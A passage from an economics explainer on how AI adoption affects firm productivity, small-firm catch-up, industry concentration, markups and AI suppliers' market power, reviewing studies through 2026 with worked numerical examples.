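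Average gains are also a poor test of whether AI is widening gaps between firms. If one firm in ten gained 10% from AI and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be only 1% and nine executives in ten would report no effect, which is close to what the surveys found. The gap at the top would have widened a great deal if the firms that gained were already leading, but narrowed if they were laggards.

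### Why results up to 2025 reveal little about agents

Most of these results come from a period when few firms used agents. The data on patenting companies end in 2021, and the data on European firms end in 2024. The executive surveys and annual reports run through the end of 2025. Among OpenAI's enterprise customers, agents did not produce most of the tokens until sometime between March and June 2026.

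Before then, many people used AI for only a small part of their work. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If every employee in a firm did the same in a 40-hour week and worked 30% faster during those hours, the firm's output would rise by about 1.1%. Sales can easily change by more than that from one year to the next, so an executive could reasonably report no effect. If agents gave the same 30% improvement over ten hours a week, output would rise by 7.5%.

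AI can raise productivity a lot on particular tasks but only a little across a firm. Aldasoro and colleagues cite experiments in which AI raised productivity by 14 to 40% in writing and customer service. Those tasks are only part of what most firms do, and time saved on them raises output only if employees use it for other productive work.

Agents could also bring a new J-curve. A firm that reorganised its software department around them in spring 2026 may still be paying for the change, so its 2026 accounts could look worse than if it had done nothing. A poor result for 2026 would then be as hard to interpret as the null results for 2023 to 2025.

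This does not mean that large gains are coming. Employees have to check what agents produce, and a firm may be unable to sell the extra output. The positive results are also a poor guide to future gains, because the 8.9% gain at patenting companies came mostly from predictive AI at unusually inventive businesses. The executives forecast a modest 1.8% rise in revenue per worker for 2026, but they did so before agent use grew rapidly. The first good test of those forecasts will come in 2027, when most companies publish full accounts for 2026.

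## Could AI help smaller and weaker firms catch up?

AI seems to help some small firms grow, especially young firms and those that get it through software they already use. There is much less evidence that it helps weak firms catch up. On a Chinese shopping platform, the smallest merchants made the largest proportional gains, but in an experiment in Kenya, struggling business owners did worse with AI advice. Small firms are not always weak, so helping them narrows the productivity gap only if they were behind.

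### The case that AI narrows the gap

Large firms can more easily afford the data, specialists and computing power needed to build their own AI. Smaller firms can instead rent a model, which leaves most of those costs to the supplier, and the price of using models has been falling. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) describes several ways this could help smaller firms compete.

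One way AI could help smaller firms catch up is by letting a small team do work that used to need a large, skilled staff. A furniture maker with six employees probably has no translator or data analyst. A chatbot may be worse than either, but it can translate the product pages for an export market or find out which chairs sell best in spring. A large competitor already employs people to do this, so it may gain less from the same tool.

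Rented AI can also lower the minimum efficient scale, which is the smallest output at which a firm's average cost is about as low as it will get. The average cost of a unit is

average cost = F ÷ Q + c

where F is the fixed cost, Q is the number of units and c is the cost of making one more. Suppose an online shop pays someone $50,000 a year to photograph its products and write the listings. It needs 50,000 orders a year to bring that cost down to $1 per order. If a $500 subscription did the job equally well, 500 orders would be enough. A large shop would save money too, but it would lose most of its cost advantage over small ones.

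AI could also bring customers to small firms. A shopper who asks an AI tool to compare kettles may buy from a company they would not have found on their own. However, this depends on how the tool ranks sellers, and the OECD warns that biased or opaque rankings could steer customers towards particular suppliers.

The OECD also acknowledges that barriers keep many small firms from adopting AI, and warns that large firms may buy promising rivals before they become a threat. Many of the paper's examples come from press reports, and the OECD describes them as illustrative because there is little research on the subject. The examples show how AI could help small firms compete, but they don't measure how often this happens.

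### AI built into a shopping platform

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of catching up. It studies a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that added generative AI to the software its merchants use to run their shops. From April 2024, merchants could use it to create product images, videos and titles. From July, it also produced daily performance reports, suggested products and suppliers, and helped with customer service. Merchants got one month free and then paid RMB 99 (about $14) a month.

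The economists matched merchants that adopted the tool with similar ones that did not, and compared how their sales changed. They focused on merchants with annual sales below RMB 5 million (about $700,000). Adoption raised these merchants' monthly sales by 51.6% and their number of orders by 47.0%, so almost all of the sales growth came from more orders rather than larger ones. A separate instrumental-variable analysis supported the result.

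AI seems to have helped in two ways. It reduced routine work, so adopters changed their listings more often and spent less staff time per order. It also gave merchants information, and the gains were largest in markets where demand was hard to predict, especially for small firms. A large merchant can learn what sells from its own orders, but a small one has few orders to learn from. The platform's AI can help fill that gap because it draws on data from all its merchants.

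When the smallest merchants' sales grow by a larger percentage, the ratio between large and small firms' sales narrows, but the gap in money may not. Barwick and colleagues also conclude that AI expanded the market rather than just moving sales from non-adopters to adopters. In product categories where buyers and sellers had lacked good information, existing firms sold more, and more new firms and products entered the market.

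A gain of 52% from a $14 subscription is surprisingly large. Merchants that were about to expand may have been more likely to try the tool, and matching can't fully account for that difference. The estimate also excludes merchants with sales above RMB 5 million, so it doesn't show whether small merchants narrowed the gap with the platform's largest sellers. It measures sales rather than productivity, although the fall in staff time per order suggests that productivity also rose.

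The platform also spared its merchants most of the difficult work of adopting AI, because it already held their sales records and put the AI where they would see it. A builder or dentist who buys a chatbot subscription has to work out alone what to use it for.

### American small businesses that pay for AI

*Scaling up* (2026), by the JPMorganChase Institute, part of the American bank JPMorganChase, covers small businesses beyond a single shopping platform. It uses transaction records from about 124,000 of them to examine how revenue and expenses changed after businesses began paying for AI regularly, and compares these businesses with others that had tried AI but did not use it regularly.

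Lichtenberg (2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*) found that regular users brought in about $47,000 in extra revenue in the first year, or about 4% of the average regular user's previous annual revenue of roughly $1.2 million. The results depended heavily on the age of the business.

| Age of business | Revenue relative to the comparison group, months 13 to 18 |
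|---|---|
| 3 years or younger | 6.1% higher |
| 4 to 7 years | 7.3% higher |
| 8 years or older | No statistically significant difference |

The oldest group had no significant gain at any point in the 18 months.

The choice of comparison group partly addresses the selection problem, because both groups were interested enough in AI to try it and so are more alike than users and non-users would be. The JPMorganChase Institute also compared the businesses' growth as well as their size, so the result does not simply reflect larger businesses using more AI.

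But businesses may have kept paying for reasons that also affected their revenue. Suppose a café wins a large catering contract and then subscribes to a chatbot to keep up with the extra emails. Its revenue would have risen without the chatbot. A café that is losing customers may cancel its chatbot subscription to cut costs. Both cases would make AI look more useful than it is. This problem is probably worst among young businesses, the group that appeared to gain, because their revenue tends to vary more.

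The institute's method of identifying AI users could have the opposite effect. In *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses*, the first report in the same series, Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua (2026) identify users by their payments to AI services, which misses businesses that use only free chatbots. If some businesses in the comparison group used free tools every day, the measured difference would be too small.

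Chi Mac, who co-wrote *Scaling up*, told Lichtenberg that the data cannot show why older businesses did not gain. She suggested that their established ways of working may make AI harder to integrate, or that they may lack the staff to do it. Lichtenberg compares these businesses to factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor around 1900 but kept the old layout, with belts driving every machine at the same speed. Productivity rose at factories that rebuilt on one floor and put a small motor on each machine. This explanation also fits American manufacturing data, in which older plants lost the most productivity after adopting AI.

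Younger businesses that used AI regularly became larger, but not necessarily more productive. Across businesses of all ages, first-year expenses rose by about $31,000 and profit margins hardly changed. A business that hires 4% more staff to earn 4% more revenue is no more productive. This may be why the result looks better than the one from Europe, where Aldasoro and colleagues found no clear gain in revenue per employee at firms with fewer than 50 employees.

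### Advice for business owners

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, avoided the selection problem by randomly choosing which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI assistant. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4 to give business advice. This early version of the paper describes 640 entrepreneurs, while a later summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute gives the number as over 300.

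The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better, though this second estimate is less certain. If a strong business earned $200 a week and a weak one $100, these changes would mean the strong business earned about 2.6 times as much as the weak one, up from twice as much.

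Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have followed different parts of it. Suppose an AI assistant suggests that a hair salon cut its prices, advertise more and offer a new treatment. An owner who knows the salon's costs may see that lower prices would lose money and try the new treatment instead. A less capable owner may simply cut prices.

This could also explain why the smallest firms gained most on the Chinese platform. Much of that tool's work was on well-defined jobs, such as making a product picture, which leave less room for a bad decision than advice on how to run a business does. In the model Barwick and colleagues use, weaker firms gain more if AI mainly supplies something they lack, but stronger firms gain more if success depends on choosing and using AI's output well.

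Models newer than GPT-4 may give weak performers fewer bad ideas. Agents might also carry out good ideas that an owner has no time for, but the owner would still have to decide what to ask for and when to stop.

Training might improve those decisions. In an experiment described in *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper, researchers gave some of 515 high-growth start-ups information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds* reports that all 515 were taking a three-month programme at the business school INSEAD, and that the hope was to get them to look beyond obvious uses such as email.

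That revenue result should be treated with caution, because a few very successful companies can greatly raise the average for a group of start-ups. Still, the experiment suggests that some firms are held back more by a lack of ideas about where to use AI than by a lack of access to it. Sharing examples costs little, so a trade association or government agency could help many firms this way. It is less clear whether this would work for laggards. The founders in the experiment had joined a demanding programme for fast-growing companies, whereas the weak performers in Kenya already had plenty of suggestions and seem to have followed the wrong ones.

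### Why helping novices is different from helping weak firms

In several well-known studies, AI helped the least experienced or least skilled workers most. Examples include Noy and Zhang (2023) on professional writing and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) on customer service. The OECD sees such results as a reason to think AI could help new firms enter skilled industries.

These experiments compare how much different workers gain from the same tool, often inside one company, so they do not show that weak firms catch up. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, for example, tested AI on 758 knowledge workers at a single firm, the Boston Consulting Group. If a tool brought a consulting firm's weakest employees up to the level of its best, the firm would become more productive, and its lead over a rival without the tool would grow.

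The table shows how this could happen at two imaginary firms with ten workers each. Without AI, an experienced worker produces $100 of output an hour and a novice $70. AI raises experienced workers' output by 5% and novices' by 30%.

| | Strong firm: 8 experienced, 2 novices | Weak firm: 2 experienced, 8 novices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm uses AI | $940 an hour | $760 an hour | 1.24 |
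| Both firms use AI | $1,022 | $938 | 1.09 |
| Only the strong firm uses AI | $1,022 | $760 | 1.34 |

When both firms use AI, the weak firm catches up because it has more novices. When only the strong firm uses it, the gap between the firms grows, even though novices in the strong firm have almost caught up with their colleagues. The case in the last row is a realistic possibility because large and well-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI.

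The weak firm in this example is also behind only because its staff are inexperienced. Many firms are behind because of old equipment, poor management or a product that few people want. If both firms had the same mix of staff but the weak one lost a fifth of its working time to bad scheduling, AI would raise output at both by the same percentage and the ratio of their outputs would not change.

Once novices produce nearly as much as experienced staff, a strong firm can also save on wages by hiring more of them. A weak firm may already employ mostly novices, so it has less to save.

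The worker experiments make it more plausible that a small firm can manage without an expert it can't afford. But to find out whether weak firms catch up, researchers need to give AI to randomly chosen firms and measure the firms' results, as Otis and colleagues did.

### Cheap computing and ready-to-use data

Even if every firm can rent the same AI model, some have far more data to use with it. *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2026) models how a firm turns raw data into useful knowledge. In the model, more raw data can overload a firm that lacks the AI to process it, leaving the firm worse off. Better AI therefore helps firms with a lot of data most.

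Suppose a supermarket chain has records of millions of purchases, and a corner shop has a drawer of till receipts. Cheaper computing would let the chain analyse its records, but the corner shop would still have almost nothing to analyse. If both could buy a ready-made forecast of local demand for milk, the corner shop would gain more, because the chain could make a similar forecast from its own records.

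The economists tested the model with data from 2000 to 2023, using two events that no ordinary firm could have controlled. In 2006, Amazon launched Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. In 2017, researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The results supported both predictions. Better computing gave data-rich firms the largest advantage, while access to processed data made industries more dynamic and less concentrated.

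An earlier version, *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2025), reports that processed data also narrowed the performance gap between "AI leaders and laggards". The laggards are firms with little AI. Many may be small, but the result is not a direct comparison of small and large firms.

The findings fit the Chinese experience well. The platform combined information from all its merchants and gave each of them the results, so a small shop benefited from other merchants' orders. A general chatbot offers some of the same benefit because it is trained on a huge amount of public text. But it has no information about a shop's own customers unless the shop supplies it, and a business with good records can supply more.

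Generative AI plays only a small part in these results, since the data end about a year after ChatGPT appeared. The 2017 date marks a research advance that most firms could not use immediately. The results apply to today's language models only if those models work like earlier improvements in computing. They may not, because they can read messy documents that older software could not. A small firm with poorly organised records might therefore gain more than this research implies.

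### Catching up or being replaced

The average gap between the best firms and the rest can narrow because laggards improve or because better new firms replace them. Suppose a leading firm makes $120 an hour and three laggards make $60 each. If AI raises each laggard to $73, they have begun to catch up. If instead one laggard closes and a new firm enters at $100, the average below the leader also rises to about $73, even though the two remaining laggards still make $60.

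Much of the encouraging evidence concerns new firms. Lichtenberg reports from the institute's data that 6.5% of small businesses founded in 2025 paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2% of those founded in 2019. The 2025 group reached 10% adoption in about six months, while the 2019 group took more than six years. The difference is partly because the tools on sale in 2019 were far more limited, but new firms can also organise their work around AI from the start.

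AI may also help people start firms. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. Most were running ordinary businesses such as restaurants, online stores and beauty practices. The figure shows interest in using AI, but it doesn't measure how many of these businesses would have failed or never opened without it.

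*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on American start-ups. It compares them by how much of their work before ChatGPT's release could be affected by generative AI. After the release, the more exposed start-ups cut jobs within two quarters, mainly in junior roles. They also became more productive, grew faster and raised new rounds of funding sooner. Venture capital investors began making smaller and more frequent investments, which helped more firms to start. Hiring by these new firms offset the job cuts at existing ones.

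Some new firms are organised around AI from the beginning. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) calls start-ups AI-native if they use AI in their own work or build it into what they sell, and compares them with other start-ups of the same age in the same industry. The companies came from Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups, and from a broader set of companies with venture capital funding. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees, a larger share of engineers, and smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers, but their valuations were similar to those of the other start-ups.

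A firm with the same valuation and 25% fewer employees is worth a third more per employee. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the difference in headcount was only 12% in the broader group, which would make the advantage about 14%. The higher figure may therefore be specific to the unusual companies Y Combinator selects. A valuation also reflects what investors hope a company will earn, so enthusiasm for AI could raise it before the company sells anything. Kim and Koning found that these start-ups stayed small largely because they built AI into their products, and less because their staff used AI tools for existing tasks. A plumbing company or restaurant would find it hard to build AI into what it sells.

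These start-ups also differ from typical struggling businesses in whom they employ. According to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*, their staff tend to be senior, educated at elite universities and based in Silicon Valley. Such firms may challenge large incumbents, which would be good for competition. But if the most successful of them join the leading firms in their industries, they will raise the productivity frontier and leave older laggards even further behind.

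## Does AI adoption make industries more concentrated or raise markups?

American industries that invested more in AI during the 2010s became more concentrated, but this link has nearly disappeared since 2019. Markups have continued to rise faster in industries that hire more people with AI skills, though part of that rise may come from how economists measure markups. It is uncertain how much of either change AI caused. The American evidence comes mainly from listed companies that employ AI specialists rather than buying ready-made AI.

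### Predictive AI in the 2010s

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) studied listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, when business AI was mostly predictive. They measured each company's AI investment by the share of its employees with AI skills, using CVs that covered about 64% of the American workforce in 2018.

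Each skill's relation to AI was measured by how often job advertisements that asked for it also asked for a core AI skill, such as machine learning. This share was 90% for TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. An employee counted as an AI worker in a given job if their CV entry for it included one of the skills most closely related to AI.

A company whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than average increased its sales by about 20% more over the eight years. The extra growth began two or three years after the investment in AI, and companies that invested had not been growing faster beforehand. The table shows how the result varied with a company's size in 2010, after adjusting for other differences between companies.

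| Size in 2010, by number of employees | Extra sales growth | Extra employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2% |
| Middle third | 18% | 16% |
| Largest third | 20% | 18% |

Medium-sized companies gained almost as much as the largest, so the main difference is between the smallest third and the rest. Removing the top 5% of companies by size hardly changed the overall result, so it does not depend on a few superstar firms. But even the smallest third were listed companies, so the table does not cover small private businesses such as corner shops.

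Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. For each additional standard deviation of AI investment, the largest company's share of its industry's sales rose by 1.4 percentage points and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose by 0.012, or 120 points on the scale US antitrust agencies use. Both estimates are only weakly significant after controlling for industry size and wages. In official data that include private firms, concentration rose more, and the four largest firms gained a significantly larger share of sales.

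Total sales grew by 17% more, and employment by 20% more, in industries with one standard deviation more AI investment, so the largest companies do not seem to have grown simply by taking customers from their rivals. However, Babina and colleagues acknowledge that these industries may have differed from others in ways unrelated to AI.

During this period, AI investment was associated with larger market shares for big companies, but not with a wider gap in measured productivity. Companies that invested more in AI registered about 13% more trademarks and 24% more product patents, but their sales per worker and total factor productivity did not change. They seem to have grown by offering more and better products rather than by producing more from the same inputs. Their markups, or prices relative to costs, did not change either.

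### The link with concentration after 2019

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, repeated the industry analysis with job advertisements instead of CVs and extended it to 2025. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in industries where the share of job advertisements related to AI grew by one standard deviation more.

| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
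|---|---|---|
| Largest company's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +26 log points | +0.6 log points |
| Average markup | +5.2 log points | +4.2 log points |

The drop in the first row is probably too large to be due to chance. The later estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so an effect near 8 points is unlikely. The drop is surprising because AI hiring was accelerating. The share of US job ads that listed AI skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 2.6% in 2025, with the fastest growth after ChatGPT appeared. If AI mainly helped the largest companies, its link with concentration should have become stronger.

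The size of the earlier effect is less certain than its direction. Firooz and colleagues' estimate of 8.1 points is almost six times the 1.4 points that Babina and colleagues found for the same years. Part of the difference arises because the higher estimate excludes industries with fewer than five listed companies. Including them lowers it to 5.6 points.

Both estimates come from listed companies, whose sales can become more concentrated without any change in the market. Suppose the largest of five listed companies makes 40% of their combined sales. If a private investor buys a competitor with 15% and takes it off the stock market, the largest company's share of the remaining listed companies' sales rises to 47%, though customers have the same choices as before.

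Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to AI use. Firooz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for terms that would identify jobs in generative AI, and the list included "transformers", "palm" and "workflow automation". An electricity company hiring someone to repair its transformers could count as hiring for AI. Such errors usually make a real link look weaker, but they would have affected both periods, so they don't easily explain the change between them. The pandemic more plausibly complicates the comparison, because it moved sales between companies for reasons unrelated to AI and falls entirely within the second period.

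### How adoption could first raise concentration and then lower it

Firooz and colleagues built a model in which the effect of AI on concentration reverses as adoption spreads. Firms in the model differ in productivity, and the more productive ones are larger. Each firm can adopt AI by paying a fixed cost, which covers things like reorganising production, securing data and training staff. An adopter can replace some of its ordinary labour with AI and specialists working together, which makes each unit cheaper to produce.

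A saving on each unit is worth more to a firm that sells more units. Firms in the model therefore adopt AI if and only if their productivity is above a certain threshold.

When AI becomes cheaper or better, the firms that already use it, which are the large ones, use more of it and win sales from the rest. The minimum size at which firms adopt AI also falls, so some smaller firms start using it and win sales back. The first effect is stronger until many firms use AI, so concentration rises at first and later falls.

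The table illustrates this with an imaginary industry of ten firms, in which AI raises an adopter's sales by 20%.

| Firms using AI | Adoption rate | Large firm's sales | Three medium firms' sales | Six small firms' sales | Large firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $40.0m | $36.0m | $24.0m | 40.0% |
| Large firm only | 10% | $48.0m | $36.0m | $24.0m | 44.4% |
| Large and medium firms | 40% | $48.0m | $43.2m | $24.0m | 41.7% |
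| All | 100% | $48.0m | $43.2m | $28.8m | 40.0% |

If AI improved while only the large firm used it, raising that firm's sales by 30% instead of 20%, its share would reach 46.4%. The later fall in concentration only returns the small firms to the share they had before any firm used AI, so falling concentration would not necessarily mean that AI had helped them overtake anyone.

Large firms have more data, which could give them a lasting advantage. To test this, Firooz and colleagues ran a version of the model in which firms improve their AI with their own data. Concentration still rose and then fell.

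### Has the United States passed the turning point?

In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. According to the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, so Firooz and colleagues conclude that concentration is likely to fall as adoption spreads. But 18% is not much more than 15%, and other measures of adoption lead to different conclusions.

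| Measure of American adoption | Rate | Position relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI used to produce goods or services, 2025 | 7% | Well before it |
| Adoption in the model itself | 15.2% | Almost exactly at it |
| AI used in any business function, end of 2025 | 18% | Slightly past it |
| AI used in any business function, October 2026 | 24.6% | Well past it |

The first and third rows differ mainly because of the survey question, a problem Castellacci also points out. The second row comes from Firooz and colleagues' attempt to match their model to American data as closely as they could. They aimed for 18% but got 15.2%. In the model, the American economy is therefore at the top of the curve, where slightly more adoption would hardly change concentration.

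The October 2026 adoption rate suggests the country is now past the peak. But adopters in the model have paid to rebuild part of their production around AI, while the Census survey also counts a florist who uses a chatbot to write ads. Most American adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions. If only firms that have made larger changes should count, the relevant rate could still be below 15%.

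The 15% figure for the peak also depends partly on how the economists measure concentration, which is by the share of sales that goes to the largest 10% of firms. When a lower adoption cost brings in new users, the first ones all belong to that group and raise its share. Once most of the group uses AI, further adopters come from outside it and reduce its share, so we should expect a peak somewhat above 10%. Concentration also rises and then falls when measured by the share of the largest 1% of firms, but by the same reasoning that peak could come earlier.

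The model offers a reason why the link between AI adoption and concentration could weaken, but its timing also doesn't match the data well. Adoption was probably below 15% for most of 2019 to 2025, so according to the model, AI should still have been raising concentration during those years, but the link had already disappeared.

The model also leaves out the transition between the economies it compares, which differ in their level of AI use. The number of firms that produce goods is fixed, so start-ups can't enter and laggards can't close. In *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, Beraja and Buera model entry and exit in innovative industries and find almost the opposite sequence. Many firms enter at first, then most of them close, and the industry becomes concentrated as a few survivors grow through innovation. If AI follows that pattern, the weak link since 2019 could reflect an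 early stage with many firms.

Firooz and colleagues label their paper an incomplete draft, so its estimates may change. They also describe their method inconsistently, with the text and the notes to the main results differing on whether firms' markups were weighted by costs or by sales, but they report that both methods give similar results.

### Cloud computing and AI in China

Evidence from China supports the view that AI can raise concentration, and suggests a different reason. *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) examines how Chinese industries changed after a sudden shift in the cost of cloud computing.

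| | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | More | No effect |
| Closures | More, among firms of all sizes | Fewer, with larger firms benefiting |
| Mergers | More | Fewer |
| Concentration | Lower | Higher |

Cloud computing seems to have made it easier to start a firm and harder for existing firms to stay in business. A start-up can rent servers without raising money to buy them. AI, by contrast, seems to have protected established firms. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues also report that firms exposed to cloud computing raised more money by selling shares, but among firms exposed to AI, only the large ones did.

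In this account, concentration rises because large firms are less likely to close and no additional start-ups enter to compete with them. Firooz and colleagues' model cannot capture this because its firms never close.

The Chinese result may not apply to generative AI. A firm that rents a chatbot by the month avoids most of the initial cost, as it does when it rents servers, so generative AI's effect on competition could be closer to that of cloud computing. When the Chinese shopping platform added generative AI to its merchants' software, more new firms entered some of its markets. But cloud computing does not always help small firms. Mihet and colleagues found that cheaper computing in the United States mainly helped firms that already had a lot of data.

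### How a firm's size affects its markup

Markups can rise even while concentration falls. In Firooz and colleagues' model, customers become less sensitive to a firm's price as the firm grows relative to others. If q is the firm's output relative to total output, with 1 being roughly an average firm, the percentage of sales volume that it loses after a 1% price rise is

e = 7.21 × q^(−0.24)

and its markup is again e ÷ (e − 1). For a firm with q = 4, the second part of the formula for e is 4^(−0.24), or about 0.717. That makes e about 5.17, and the markup is 5.17 ÷ 4.17, or 1.24.

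| Relative size (q) | Sales volume lost after a 1% price rise (e) | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 7.2% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 1.24 |

The two numbers in the formula, 7.21 and 0.24, are based on earlier estimates, unrelated to AI, of how markups vary across firms. In the model, AI affects markups only by changing firms' relative sizes.

The average markup, weighted by sales, can rise because large firms grow and raise their own markups, or because a larger share of sales goes to firms whose markups were already high. As adoption spreads, the effect on the average markup depends on why it is spreading. If AI becomes cheaper or better, existing users keep cutting their costs, and the average markup continues to rise even after concentration starts to fall. If AI becomes easier to adopt, for example because it takes less work to set up, the average markup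 rises at first, then falls as smaller firms with lower markups adopt AI and gain sales.

Because markups rose with AI hiring in both periods, Firooz and colleagues infer that cheaper and better AI was the main cause of adoption. Price data from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* support this inference. The quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But the OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task, so the total cost of using AI could rise even as each token becomes cheaper.

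A firm's markup can rise while its price falls. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $11.60, a markup of 1.16. If AI cuts the cost to $9 and the markup rises to 1.20, the price falls to $10.80. The firm keeps 20 cents of the $1 saving, and its customers pay 80 cents less.

Firooz and colleagues find that a small subsidy for firms that use AI would benefit society, even though it would raise the average markup. Firms with market power produce less than would be best for their customers, and a subsidy encourages them to produce more. In their model, the best subsidy is about 3% of AI users' revenue, which would benefit society as much as raising everyone's consumption by 0.35%. The benefit shrinks if the subsidy is larger. These figures exclude any harm from political influence or from large firms buying up their rivals.

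### Are the measured markups real?

The link between AI and markups is much better supported for the years since 2019 than for the 2010s. The estimate for the 2010s, 5.2 log points, was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Firooz and colleagues included industries with fewer than five listed companies. The same change reduced the estimate for the later years only from 4.2 to 3.5 log points. The weak result for the 2010s is consistent with Babina and colleagues' finding that companies' markups did not change when they invested in AI.

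But even the later result may partly reflect how markups are calculated. Firooz and colleagues calculate changes in markups from the ratio of a company's sales to its cost of goods sold (the direct cost of making what it sells). This is a simple form of the production approach, in which a change in technology can look like a higher markup.

Suppose a company has $100 million in sales and $80 million in direct costs, so its ratio of sales to direct costs is 1.25. It then replaces $4 million of production labour with $4 million of AI software and specialists, which it records as overheads. Direct costs fall to $76 million and the ratio rises to 1.32. That increase of about 5 log points is as large as the links the economists found, even though the company's prices and profit haven't changed.

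Under the model's formula, a firm of average size would have to grow to about 2.6 times its relative size to raise its markup by 4.2 log points. If many firms had grown that much, concentration should have risen too, but it barely moved after 2019. Most of the measured rise in markups therefore probably has a cause other than growth in firms' relative size. Accounting may have changed, or companies may have used AI to make better products, for which customers would pay more.

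### Using AI and inventing it

Firms that invent AI seem to gain more market power than those that only use it. In *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a study for the OECD, Calligaris and colleagues found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. AI patents, by contrast, were associated with more concentrated sales and faster markup growth, especially in information and communication technology.

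There is reason to expect this difference. If one insurer buys a fraud detection tool, its competitors can usually buy it too, and competition will make them pass the savings on as lower premiums. But an insurer that invents and patents a better tool can keep it from competitors for years.

This could also explain why Firooz and colleagues found a link between AI and markups while the OECD found none for adoption. A company that advertises for machine learning engineers is usually building or adapting AI, so companies identified through job advertisements may be more like the OECD's inventors than its ordinary users.

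However, faster markup growth in the technology sector does not necessarily mean that competition has weakened. AI is one of the products the sector sells, and as with other software, a high markup may be just enough to cover development costs. To tell whether inventors' market power has grown, researchers would also need to examine their profits after those costs.

The lack of a statistically significant link for adopters doesn't rule one out, and the result applies only to older kinds of AI. For generative AI, the study has descriptive evidence on firms' exposure, meaning how far the technology could affect their work. This evidence suggests opportunities for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities. Exposed firms may not use AI at all, so the evidence points to possible effects rather than measured ones.

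New AI companies could limit the inventors' market power, and the OECD study describes an active start-up scene with plenty of venture capital. But large established companies frequently buy these start-ups, so some of this potential competition could disappear before it affects prices.

### AI that sets prices

One use of AI, pricing, is directly connected with markups. In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2024) identified firms that advertised jobs in AI-powered pricing. These jobs had spread to more industries than other types of AI job, and larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing. Adopters' sales, employment, assets and markups then grew faster than other firms'. Firooz and colleagues note that the link was particularly strong among large firms.

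Adams and colleagues explain this with a model in which a firm doesn't know exactly how much its customers are willing to pay and invests in AI to find out. For example, suppose an online shop buys lamps for $10 each and sells them in two towns. At a price of P dollars, it sells 300 − 10P lamps a month in the first town and 400 − 10P in the second.

| | One price for both towns | A separate price for each town |
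|---|---|---|
| Price in the first town | $22.50 | $20 |
| Price in the second town | $22.50 | $25 |
| Lamps sold | 75 + 175 = 250 | 100 + 150 = 250 |
| Revenue | $5,625 | $5,750 |
| Cost of the lamps | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Ratio of revenue to cost | 2.25 | 2.30 |
| Profit before other costs | $3,125 | $3,250 |

Without AI, the shop knows only the total demand, so it does best by charging $22.50 everywhere. With AI, it can tell the towns apart, so it lowers the price in one and raises it in the other. Its markup and profit rise, even though it sells the same number of lamps and has no fewer competitors. Customers are better off in the town where the price fell and worse off in the town where it rose.

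In this example, the markup rises because the shop makes better use of the market power it already has. A firm whose customers would all leave after a small price rise could not profit from knowing more about them. AI pricing should therefore raise markups most at firms that already face little competition, which may be why the link is stronger among large firms.

An industry's markups could also rise without the industry becoming more concentrated, as happened in the American data after 2019. AI pricing could account for some of that rise, though Firooz and colleagues did not separate it from other uses of AI. Selection is also a problem, since the firms that hired pricing specialists were already larger and more productive, and some may have been about to raise their prices anyway.

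## Do the companies that supply AI gain market power as adoption spreads?

The supply of chips and cloud computing is highly concentrated, but AI labs still compete hard with one another. A language model of a given quality cost nearly 80% less to use in April 2026 than in January 2024, and developers rarely keep a leading position for more than a few months. But Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than the cost of serving its customers, so labs may have market power even though prices are falling. Wider adoption could strengthen the labs by funding better models and making customers less likely to leave. But it also creates large customers that can bargain for discounts or switch to a rival.

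### From chips to applications

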